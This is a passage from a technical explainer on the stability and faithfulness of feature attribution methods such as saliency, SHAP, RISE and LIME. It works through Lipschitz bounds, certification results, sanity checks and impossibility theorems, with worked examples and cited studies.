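2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of the pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. If a pixel gets the same label in more than 75% of noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence, certify that label. Otherwise abstain.

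The certified radius is $\sigma\Psi^{-1}(0.75)=0.10$ in the 2-norm. If the image changes by less than this, the pixel's share of the vote can fall from 75% but stays above half, so the majority label can't change, although a new test on the altered image might abstain. The certificate covers only this vote, not the pixel's actual score or the map of the original image without noise.

A radius of 0.10 is small. Spread evenly over an ImageNet photograph with values between 0 and 1, it changes each value by about 0.07 of a brightness level. The 8-level attacks on attribution maps move the image about 120 times as far. A stricter vote would give a larger radius, but at 95% every method's certified share dropped to zero because 100 copies are too few. If the true share were only 95%, all 100 copies would still agree 0.6% of the time, which is too often for 99.9% confidence.

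Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 photographs. At a radius of 0.10 on a ResNet-18, they could certify almost none of the pixels in maps from saliency, integrated gradients or saliency multiplied by the input, because the highest-ranked pixels vary too much between the noisy maps. SmoothGrad averages out this variation, so its result can be stable even though hardly any pixel is ranked the same way, in or out of the top group, in a clear majority of the noisy maps.

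Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules instead of plain gradients, did much better. RISE, which covers the image with random masks, had the largest certified share.

The share of certified pixels depends heavily on $K$, though. If a method returned random scores, then at $K=10$ each pixel would be in the top tenth in only 10% of the noisy copies, so with enough copies every pixel would be certified as unimportant. The share is informative when $K$ is near 50, or when it counts only the pixels certified as important.

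A map can have a high certified share at $K=50$ and still be uninformative. Anani and colleagues also computed maps at the network's last spatial layer, where each value covers a large patch of the image. Plain gradients had some of the highest certified shares there on the convolutional networks, but their maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every photograph. When the researchers put four photographs side by side and computed maps for one of the classes, the maps highlighted the right photograph no more often than chance.

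## Does Lipschitz continuity protect attributions that work by removing features?

Lipschitz continuity does protect removal-based attributions, with some qualifications. These attributions are computed by adding, subtracting and averaging the model's outputs, without using its derivatives, so a limit on how fast the output changes also limits how fast the attributions change. An occlusion score, for example, is the difference between two outputs. If the model has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the input moves by a distance $D$, each output changes by at most $LD$, so the score changes by at most $2LD$. This limit halves when $D$ halves, unlike the $2L$ limit for saliency maps, which doesn't depend on $D$.

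But the limit for the whole list of scores can be very large, and the model has to be smooth for inputs with missing features too. Some methods also add jumps. A stable score can still be wrong. In *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) constructed Lipschitz-continuous models whose exact Shapley values are zero for the feature that determines the prediction.

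### The maximum function again

The saliency map of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ flips between the inputs $(0.501,0.499)$ and $(0.499,0.501)$. To compute Shapley values, we count a missing feature as zero. At the first input, $x_1$ raises the output by 0.501 if it is added first and by 0.002 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2515. $x_2$ raises the output by 0.499 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2495.

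| Method | At $(0.501,\,0.499)$ | At $(0.499,\,0.501)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | $(0.2515,\,0.2495)$ | $(0.2495,\,0.2515)$ |
| RISE (each feature kept half the time) | $(0.501,\,0.500)$ | $(0.500,\,0.501)$ |
| Occlusion | $(0.002,\,0)$ | $(0,\,0.002)$ |

The Shapley values move by 0.0028, exactly as far as the input. For positive inputs, they never move more than 1.14 times as far.

The feature with the highest score still changes in all three rows. This hardly matters for Shapley values and RISE, because the two scores are almost equal. The occlusion scores are close to zero because either feature can replace the other. The Lipschitz limit applies only to the raw scores. If software rescales the occlusion scores to add up to 1, they become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the same flip as in the saliency map.

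### A bound for Shapley values

In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a bound for a model with $d$ features. Let $x_S$ be the input $x$ with every feature outside the set $S$ replaced by zero. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the differences $f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)$.

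1. Compare two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Masking both in the same way can't increase the distance between them, so $f(x_S)$ and $f(x'_S)$ differ by at most $L\|x-x'\|_2$.
2. Each difference in the average contains two outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\|x-x'\|_2$. The average can't change by more than that either.
3. This holds for each of the $d$ scores. If all of them change by the maximum, the Euclidean length of the total change is $\sqrt d$ times as large.

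Therefore

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The same bound holds for occlusion. For RISE it is $\sqrt d\,L$, because a RISE score averages single outputs instead of differences.

The factor $2\sqrt d$ makes this a weak guarantee for images. For a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs, the factor is about 776. For a 1-Lipschitz score and the usual certified radius of 0.14, the Shapley values could change by a total of 110. The scores of such a network are usually far smaller than this, so the bound would allow a completely different map. In practice people usually remove whole patches, so $d$ is the number of patches, and the factor is 28 for 196 patches.

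### Does the limit have to grow with the number of features?

Lipschitz continuity does protect occlusion attributions. For example, the function $\min(x_1,\dots,x_d)$, which returns the smallest of $d$ positive numbers, has Lipschitz constant 1. Covering any feature makes the output zero, so every occlusion score equals the whole output. If the smallest feature rises by a small amount $t$, all $d$ scores rise by $t$, and the list of scores moves by $\sqrt d\,t$, or $388t$ for the photograph.

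RISE has the same problem even for the function $f(x)=x_1$. If RISE keeps each feature with probability $1/2$, the first feature gets the score $x_1$ and every other feature gets $x_1/2$, because the output averages $x_1/2$ when any one of those others is kept. When $x_1$ rises by $t$, the vector of scores moves by about $\sqrt d\,t/2$.

For Shapley values, the dependence on $d$ comes from the proof. Step 3 assumes that all the scores can change by the maximum at once, but they share the same outputs, and a rise in one output raises some scores while lowering others. Let $g(S)$ be the change in the output when $x$ becomes $x'$ and only the features in $S$ are present. The size of $g(S)$ is at most $L\|x-x'\|_2$. The length of the list of score changes is the largest value of $\sum_i u_i\,[\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)]$ over all lists $u$ of length 1, and we can bound this sum as follows:

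1. Add the features in random order. Each $g(S)$ counts positively for the feature that completes $S$ and negatively for the feature that arrives next.
2. The feature that completes $S$ is equally likely to be any member of $S$, and the next one is equally likely to be any feature outside it. So $g(S)$ is multiplied by the average of $u$ inside $S$ minus its average outside.
3. For a random set of $k$ features, the root-mean-square size of this difference is at most $\sqrt{d/(d-1)}\,/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$.
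4. The sum of $1/\sqrt{k(d-k)}$ over $k=1,\dots,d-1$ is less than $\pi$ for every $d$. The total stays below $\pi$ after including the factor $\sqrt{d/(d-1)}$ and the full set of features, which has no next arrival.

So exact Shapley values with a fixed replacement for missing features satisfy

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le \pi L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

for any number of features. For the photograph, the factor drops from 776 to about 3. Within a radius of 0.14, the Shapley values of a 1-Lipschitz score can change by at most 0.44 in total. That could still be a large share of a small score, and it could still change the order of many pixels.

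### The model also has to be smooth where features are missing

A removal-based method runs the model on inputs with missing features, which may look nothing like the training data. The bounds therefore need an $L$ that also holds for those inputs, such as a global Lipschitz constant rather than a local one measured around real photographs.

This is a problem for the more general version of the bound by Khan and colleagues, which only requires the model to be probabilistically Lipschitz. This means that, for most pairs of nearby data points, the output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The astuteness of an attribution method is the share of nearby pairs whose attributions differ by at most $\lambda$ times their distance. By the theorem for Shapley values, if a share $1-\alpha$ of pairs meet the Lipschitz condition for the model, then the attributions have an astuteness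 of $1-\beta$ with $\lambda=2\sqrt d\,L$, and $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ if exact zeros are rare in the data.

The proof assumes that two masked inputs fail the test only if the original inputs do, which isn't always true. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ when $x_2$ is at least 1 and $\sin(1000x_1)$ when $x_2$ is zero, with a gradual transition in between. If $x_2$ is at least 1 throughout the data, every pair of data points passes with $L=1$. But the Shapley value of $x_1$ includes the term $\tfrac12\sin(1000x_1)$, which can change 500 times as fast as $x_1$. The proof for occlusion makes the same assumption. For RISE, Khan and colleagues prove only the version without probabilities.

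In their experiments, they estimated $L$ from pairs of data points, calculated the lowest astuteness their theorems allow, and compared it with the measured astuteness. Both figures in the table are averages over a range of $\lambda$ for four-layer networks. CXPlain estimates the effect of removing each feature on its own. Rice is a dataset of rice grain measurements, and Switch is an artificial dataset.

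| Data | Predicted minimum | SHAP | RISE | CXPlain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rice | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Switch | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

No measured value fell below the predicted minimum for any of the models tested, but the minimum was often far below the measured values. RISE usually performed worst, although its bound is half as large as the others. This is probably because RISE gives every feature a share of any change in the output, as in the example with $f(x)=x_1$.

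These numbers are weak evidence about small, deliberate changes to an input. Khan and colleagues counted two inputs as nearby if they were closer than the median distance in the training data, so half of all pairs qualified. For the neural networks, they also approximated SHAP with a gradient-based method that the theorem doesn't cover.

In *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024) object that a method's astuteness depends on the chosen $\lambda$, and propose a normalised version that doesn't. They also extend the theory to LIME, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. But their bound for integrated gradients divides by the smallest distance between any two inputs, so it is infinite if inputs can be arbitrarily close.

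### What replaces a missing feature

Khan and colleagues replace missing features with zeros. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, compare three rules:

- Baseline replacement uses a fixed value, such as zero or the average.
- Marginal replacement averages the output over values drawn from the data, whatever the remaining features are.
- Conditional replacement averages only over values that fit the remaining features. If half of a photograph shows a beach, for example, the missing half might show the sea but not a kitchen.

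Baseline and marginal replacement give two nearby inputs the same replacement values. The output for any set of remaining features therefore still has Lipschitz constant $L$, and the factors $2\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$ apply as before.

With conditional replacement, a change in the remaining features also changes the replacement values, and the constant becomes

$$L+2BM .$$

$B$ is the largest magnitude the output can have, which is 1 for a probability. $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes as the remaining features change. Lin and colleagues measure the change between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If all features are independent, $M$ is 0 and removing features doesn't weaken the Lipschitz bound.

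They calculate $M$ for jointly normal features. For two such features with variance 1 and $L=B=1$, the constant is 1 with no correlation, about 2.2 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 11 with a correlation of 0.99. The constant grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

In this case the formula's limit is too high. If $x_1$ moves by $t$, the values of $x_2$ that fit it all shift by at most $t$, so the completed input moves by at most $\sqrt2\,t$. The true constant is then at most $\sqrt2\,L$, however strong the correlation. This agrees with a test in which Lin and colleagues made two features identical. The formula gave an infinite limit, but the attributions changed only moderately.

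Conditional replacement can make attributions discontinuous if the data fall into separate groups. Suppose $x_2$ is 10 whenever $x_1$ is positive and $-10$ whenever it is negative, with both groups equally common, and let the model be $f(x)=x_2$. Change $x_1$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ and leave $x_2$ at 10. The output stays at 10, but when $x_2$ is missing, the best guess for it based on $x_1$ switches from 10 to $-10$. The Shapley values jump from $(5,5)$ to $(-5,15)$, although the model's Lipschitz constant is only 1. An attacker could use the altered input even though it doesn't fit the data.

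Lin and colleagues still see an advantage in conditional replacement, because it protects better against people who alter the model itself to hide its use of a feature.

### Do smoother networks have steadier scores?

To check whether training can help, Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant, a weak limit, and no limit. After each training step, they scaled back any weight matrix that exceeded the limit. For SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, astuteness reached 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ when the limit was stronger.

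The weak limit lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The strong limit lowered it from 97.6% to 80.9% on MNIST and from 49.7% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10. Scale alone may explain part of the gain in astuteness.

Lin and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that tends to lower the Lipschitz constant. For a dataset of 4,898 white wines with 11 measurements each, they could compute every attribution exactly from all 2,048 subsets of the measurements. They also used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, where they removed square patches from the images.

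They added random changes of several sizes to the test inputs and compared the attributions before and after. More weight decay made the Shapley values steadier on all four datasets. On the wine data and MNIST, this also held when they measured similarity by correlation or rank correlation, which don't depend on the scale of the scores. Test accuracy changed little, except on Imagenette, where strong weight decay could reduce it.

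The changes were random, so the experiments don't show what a deliberate attack could achieve. The theoretical bound covers attacks, but Lin and colleagues call it overly conservative because it uses one constant for all inputs and all sizes of change.

### LIME can jump

No amount of smoothness in the model protects LIME's attributions when LIME divides features into bins, as it can for tabular data. LIME then estimates how the output depends on whether a feature lies in the same bin as the input's value, not how the output changes with the value itself.

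If $f(x)=x$, two bins meet at 0.5, and the sampled values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then the average output is 0.25 in the lower bin and 0.75 in the upper one. An input of $x=0.499$ falls in the lower bin, so LIME gives the feature a score of $0.25-0.75=-0.5$. At $x=0.501$ the score is $+0.5$. The score is constant within each bin.

Khan and colleagues conclude that this version of LIME can't be astute, whatever the model's Lipschitz constant. Binning causes the jump. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound for a continuous version of LIME, which has no bins.

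### Smoothness with respect to masking

A different kind of smoothness concerns what happens when features appear or disappear, rather than change value. People often turn an attribution into a selection by keeping, say, the top quarter of an image's patches and hiding the rest. If the network still gives the same answer, the selection seems to explain it. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) give a counterexample in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. A vision transformer still recognised a goldfish from the quarter of a photograph that SHAP selected, but it answered "axolotl" after they revealed one more patch.

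They call a selection stable if revealing more features doesn't change the prediction. This differs from attribution stability because the photograph stays the same and nobody recomputes the attribution.

An ordinary Lipschitz constant is of little use for attributions that remove features. Revealing a patch of 28 by 28 colour pixels can move the input by up to about 48 in the 2-norm, so even a 1-Lipschitz score could change by that much. A useful bound would limit how much the output can change for each feature revealed.

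Multiplicative Smoothing sets this limit directly. Like randomised smoothing, it averages the model's outputs over many altered copies of the input, but it hides random features instead of adding noise. Each feature stays visible with probability $p$, so revealing one more feature affects only the share $p$ of copies in which the smoothing leaves it visible. Since the output for each copy is a probability between 0 and 1, the average changes by at most $p$.

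The rest works like the certificate for predictions. If $G$ is the difference between the two highest class probabilities, each revealed feature reduces it by at most $2p$. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of revealed features is less than

$$r=\frac{G}{2p}.$$

With $p=1/8$ and $G=0.9$, the radius is 3.6, so revealing three more features cannot change the prediction. $G$ can't exceed 1, so $r$ is at most $1/(2p)$. When $p$ is above one half, $r$ is below 1 and there is no guarantee even for a single feature. The same formula applies to hiding unselected features from the full image, if $G$ is measured on the full image.

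The guarantee for the average usually doesn't need to allow for sampling error. The argument doesn't require the features to be hidden independently, so Xue and colleagues can build a set of only 64 masks in which every feature is visible equally often. Running the network on all 64 gives the exact average.

They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 64 patches. Even with $p=1/8$, the guarantee can't extend beyond 4 patches, or 6% of the image. When they searched for additions that changed the prediction, selections often withstood additions of up to half the image, far more than the guarantee covers. Lower values of $p$ also reduce accuracy, because the network sees less of each image. A ResNet50 lost much more accuracy than a vision transformer or RoBERTa, a language model they tested on tweets.

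### Counting instead of proving

Because these guarantees hold for so few added features, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask the easier question of how often the prediction stays the same when up to $r$ more features are revealed at random. They call this share the stability rate and estimate it by testing random additions. This works for any model and needs neither smoothing nor a Lipschitz constant. With 150 trials, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 90% confidence. An estimate within one point with 99% confidence takes about 26,500 trials.

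If the prediction never changes during the trials, far fewer trials are enough for a similar statement. After 459 unchanged predictions, we can be 99% confident that at most 1% of the possible additions change the prediction. This is much weaker than a proof that none do, because an attacker needs only one that does. Jin and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches and selected 49, which leaves about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three more. One per cent of these is about 5,300.

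Their results for large radii also need careful interpretation. They report stability rates for up to 100 added patches, with every possible addition equally likely. There are far more ways to choose about half of the 147 hidden patches than to choose 100, so a typical trial reveals around 74.

On images, selections from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from integrated gradients and another gradient-based method, and all four did better than random selections. For RoBERTa, the differences were small.

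Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $p$ at 0.5 or more, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, especially for ResNets. They also proved that smoothing improves a lower bound on the rate. However, the proof assumes that the distance to the decision boundary stays fixed, and smoothing can reduce this distance, which would cancel some of the benefit.

Some classifiers predict by taking a vote over random subsets of the features. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) reuses these votes to compute a removal-based attribution. A feature's score is the share of subsets containing it that voted for the winning class, divided by the number of features. The method is closely related to RISE and adds only about 0.03 seconds to the prediction time.

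Wang and Jia's guarantee addresses a different threat from the usual attribution attack. Their attacker changes a few features to cause a wrong prediction and wants the explanation to look normal. The method guarantees a minimum overlap between the altered features and the features with the highest attribution scores, so the explanation can help reveal the attack.

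## Can a smooth model still have a misleading attribution?

A smooth model can still have a misleading attribution, because a Lipschitz bound can keep some attributions stable but doesn't make them correct. An attribution can stay the same throughout a neighbourhood and still assign no importance to the feature that produced the output. Two equally smooth models can also give the same output on every real input but have different attributions.

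### Stable and wrong

An attribution map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but useless, and saliency can come close to this. The earlier function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which equals $\min(x,1)$, is 1-Lipschitz. Its saliency is zero at $x=2$ and at every input less than 1 away, so it is stable there, but it is misleading because the output depends on $x$.

Saliency can mislead even when the function has no kink. Sarpong and Commey give the example $1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$, where the output is 0.993 higher than at $x=0$ but the slope is only 0.034. The curvature there is also small, about 0.17, so the saliency is stable, but it still makes $x$ look nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give the full difference, as they did for $\min(x,1)$.

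### Does the map depend on the model?

Some methods in real use come close to ignoring the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways:

- They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after.
- They trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. It memorised more than 95% of them but could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of the properly trained network.

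A map that shows what the network has learned should change in both tests. Saliency maps did, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative entries to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without a neural network.

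With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which already contain the outline. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, which somebody judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

Lin and colleagues ran the weight test on removal-based methods too. On the wine data, those attributions changed faster than integrated gradients did.

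Later work found problems with the test itself. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise passes easily. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, multiplies several factors, one of which is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance near zero, so they count as very different, which is the result the test rewards. Saliency maps of deep networks often resemble noise, so their good results may partly have the wrong cause.

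Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of upper layers can make it affect the output, so the map should leave it dark before and after. In networks with shortcuts around their layers, such as ResNet-34, even the class scores stay correlated with their original values when one layer is randomized.

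The choice of images also affects the test's result. If a picture contains only one object, almost any map will highlight it, whatever the network has learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects and compared networks trained to recognise different objects in them. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

These objections make the test a poor way to rank methods, but a map that doesn't change at all is still a bad sign. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one new method, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a VGG-16 were randomized. Those layers determine which class the network picks, so a map that stays the same when they are randomized can't explain why the network answered "cat" and not "dog". Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary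 but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for the task.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, so that $x_1=x_2$ in every real input. The three models below then make identical predictions on all the data. The last column gives the Shapley values at $(1,1)$, with missing features set to zero.

| Model | Lipschitz constant | Saliency | Shapley values |
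|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| $x_2$ | 1 | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.71 | $(½,½)$ | $(½,½)$ |

Each attribution is stable and correctly describes its own model. But no test on real data can distinguish the models, so accurate predictions are not evidence of which sensor a model uses.

A Lipschitz limit rules out some models. Any linear model $a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2$ fits the data, and its Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{a^2+(1-a)^2}$. Without a limit, the weights could be 1000 and $-999$, and the second sensor would seem to have a large negative effect. With a limit of 10, no weight can exceed about 7.6. With a limit of 1, $a$ has to lie between 0 and 1, so neither weight can be negative, but either sensor can still get all the credit. The average is the only possible model only when the limit is 0.71, the smallest that still allows a fit to the data.

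In practice, chance can decide which of two similar features a model relies on. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of strongly correlated features can have all of these properties:

- It is faithful, so it matches the order of importance in the model.
- It is stable, which here means that it survives retraining with a different random seed.
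- It is complete, so it never declares a tie.

If one good model relies more on $x_1$ and another relies more on $x_2$, a faithful and complete ranking has to put $x_1$ first for the first model and $x_2$ first for the second, so it isn't stable. A Lipschitz limit of 1 doesn't prevent this, because the models $f(x) = x_1$ and $f(x) = x_2$ both satisfy it.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties. For the two sensors, the average is about $(½,½)$, which is a fair summary of what good models have in common but may be quite wrong about the one model that a bank or hospital uses.

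### Models altered to mislead

Someone who controls a model can deliberately make its attributions misleading. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) showed that a model's owner can change its gradient-based explanations to whatever they want while keeping its predictions on real data the same. Slack and colleagues (2020) similarly altered models so that LIME and SHAP explanations hid the models' reliance on a sensitive feature.

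We can calculate how much a Lipschitz limit lets the gradients of two models differ when the models agree on all the data. Real data usually vary only in certain directions. The two models must have the same slope in those directions, but their slopes in other directions can differ. The sensor data vary along the diagonal, where both readings rise together. The first model's gradient, $(1,0)$, is the sum of $(½,½)$ along the diagonal and $(½,-½)$ across it. The second model's gradient is the sum of $(½,½)$ along the diagonal and $(-½,½)$ across it.

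If the part along the data has length $t$ and the model is $L$-Lipschitz, the other part can have a length of up to

$$\sqrt{L^2-t^2}.$$

With $L=1$ and $t=0.71$, this is 0.71, enough to shift all the credit from one sensor to the other. A smaller $L$ leaves less room for manipulation, but some remains unless $L=t$.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which the data vary. All three sensor models then get the explanation $(½,½)$, and changing how a model behaves away from the data can't affect that explanation. The method requires estimating those directions, which they call expensive and challenging for a dataset like ImageNet.

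### When removal-based methods resist

Inputs with missing features often look nothing like real data, so a model's owner can choose how the model behaves on them without changing its predictions on real inputs.

A Lipschitz limit also restricts how much two models that agree on all real inputs can differ on other inputs. If both models are $L$-Lipschitz and an input is at distance $D$ from the nearest real one, each model's output is within $LD$ of the value they share at that real input, so their outputs differ by at most $2LD$.

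This limit is useful when $D$ is small. But hiding a single patch can move a photograph by about 48, as in the goldfish example, so two 1-Lipschitz scores could differ by as much as 97 on the masked version. For comparison, the 1-Lipschitz network in the earlier example had a margin of 0.34.

Lin and colleagues give a condition that doesn't depend on smoothness. Suppose the outputs of two models never exceed $B$ in size and differ by at most $\Delta$ on realistic inputs. If a share $Q$ of the filled-in inputs is realistic, then by their Lemma 4 the two models' average outputs for any set of remaining features differ by at most

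$$\Delta\,Q+2B\,(1-Q).$$

If two classifiers' probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on realistic inputs, and 90% of the filled-in inputs are realistic, the limit is 0.21. If none of the filled-in inputs are realistic, the limit is 2, which is too large to rule anything out for probabilities.

Conditional replacement, which fills in only values that fit the remaining features, makes every filled-in input realistic. Then $Q=1$, and the difference is at most $\Delta$ (Lemma 5). Models with nearly the same predictions on real data therefore also have nearly the same attributions. For Shapley values, the argument that gave the factor $\pi$ in the previous section also applies here, so a $\Delta$ of 0.01 allows a total change of at most about 0.03. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, the same guarantee requires the models to agree on all possible inputs, including unrealistic ones.

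Lemma 5 assumes perfect conditional replacement. Real software has to estimate which replacement values fit, and whenever the estimate is wrong, Lemma 4 applies again, including its second term. The two models also have to agree on every realistic input, but a test set contains only some of those inputs.

Conditional replacement has another drawback. If the second sensor's reading is missing, the method fills it in from the first, and vice versa, so the two features get equal scores in all three sensor models. For the model $x_1$, half the credit goes to a sensor the model never uses. An engineer who relied on these scores to find out what happens if that sensor breaks would get the wrong answer.

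### The theorem about complete and linear methods

So far the trouble has come from inputs unlike the real data. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about methods with two properties:

- A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline inputs.
- A linear method treats the parts of a sum separately. If the model is $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

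SHAP and integrated gradients have both. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

Together, the properties determine every score in such a sum. Feature $j$ gets $f_j(x_j)$ minus the average of $f_j$ over the baseline. Only the function's value at the input and its values at the baseline count. Its shape near the input makes no difference. Take these three functions of one feature at $x=1$, with the single baseline 0:

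| Function | Score of $x$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$ | 0.5 | output rises |
| $\min(x,\,0.5)$ | 0.5 | none |
| $\min(x,\,1.5-x)$ | 0.5 | output falls |

If the output is the chance of getting a loan, an applicant can't tell from the score whether to raise $x$, lower it or leave it alone.

The theorem turns this into a test. Pick an input, a feature, an interval around the feature's value, and two ways the output might behave in that interval, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attributions and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer that the user can guarantee for all models of the first kind, and the sensitivity the same for the second kind. Then for every complete and linear method, and every rule for reading its scores,

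$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so the attributions guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The result holds only if the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified inside the interval and consist of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions. The result doesn't cover purely linear models, whose attributions do reveal their behaviour. The baseline also has to include values outside the interval.

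The theorem applies to a mistake that researchers make in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But a feature also gets a score of zero if its effect rises and then falls back to the baseline value.

### Does a Lipschitz limit escape the theorem?

A smooth model can still have a misleading attribution. The three functions in the table are all 1-Lipschitz, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof still works if the model class contains only Lipschitz functions.

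However, a known Lipschitz constant makes some individual scores informative. Suppose the model is 1-Lipschitz and the baseline is at a distance of 1 from the input. The highest possible score is then 1, which requires the output to rise at the maximum slope all the way from the baseline to the input. If the output falls over the last 0.25 of that distance, it can have risen by at most 0.75 before the fall, so a score above 0.75 rules out such a fall.

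The theorem still holds because the user has to be right about every model, which is impossible if a rising model and a falling model share even one score. Such a score always exists if the interval extends a distance $\delta$ on either side of the input and the baseline is at least $2\delta$ away. Whatever the function does inside the interval, there is enough distance between the interval and the baseline for it to return to its value at the input, which makes the score zero.

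### Is the worst case typical?

Bilodeau and colleagues give two answers to the objection that a guarantee for all models is a lot to ask, and that attributions might be right most of the time without one.

The first is a calculation for the simple functions $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve. For a range of baselines, any complete and linear attribution has a different sign from the slope in at least a quarter of cases.

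The second is an experiment on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks trained on each. Each attribution method was used to judge whether the output rises or falls as a given feature increases, and whether it reacts to that feature more than usual. The correct answers came from varying the feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

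The image result is less damaging than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel. People seldom ask what one pixel does, and its effect may be so small that it would be hard for any method to measure. The results for tabular data are more relevant because the features include details such as those of a credit applicant.

One reply to the theorem is that the methods shouldn't be judged on questions they don't answer. In the table above, the score of 0.5 is correct as a measure of how much higher the output is than at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey make this point about baselines in general. The theorem is compatible with that reading, but it rules out the common habit of treating a positive score as a reason to increase the feature.

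### Testing the model directly

Saliency seems to suit local questions better, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that it always detects whether the output reacts to a feature within a small enough neighbourhood. This holds for any one differentiable model, but how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1.001)$ has the same saliency at $x=1$ as a constant function, because its slope there is zero, but it starts to rise 0.001 later. No single neighbourhood size works for all 1-Lipschitz models, though a limit on the input curvature would provide one.

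It is more reliable to define the question exactly and run the model to answer it. Suppose the question is whether raising a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. Without further information, no number of trials can rule this out, because the change might occur only in a narrow spike between the tested values. A Lipschitz constant $L$ excludes such spikes, because if the output differs from its original value by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it still differs at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$ away.

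With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, three evenly spaced trials are enough to distinguish such a model from one that doesn't react at all. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse random trials instead, and the number needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they need about 20,000 runs of a 1-Lipschitz model to detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability. A Lipschitz bound can therefore make the direct test reliable even when it can't do so for the attribution.

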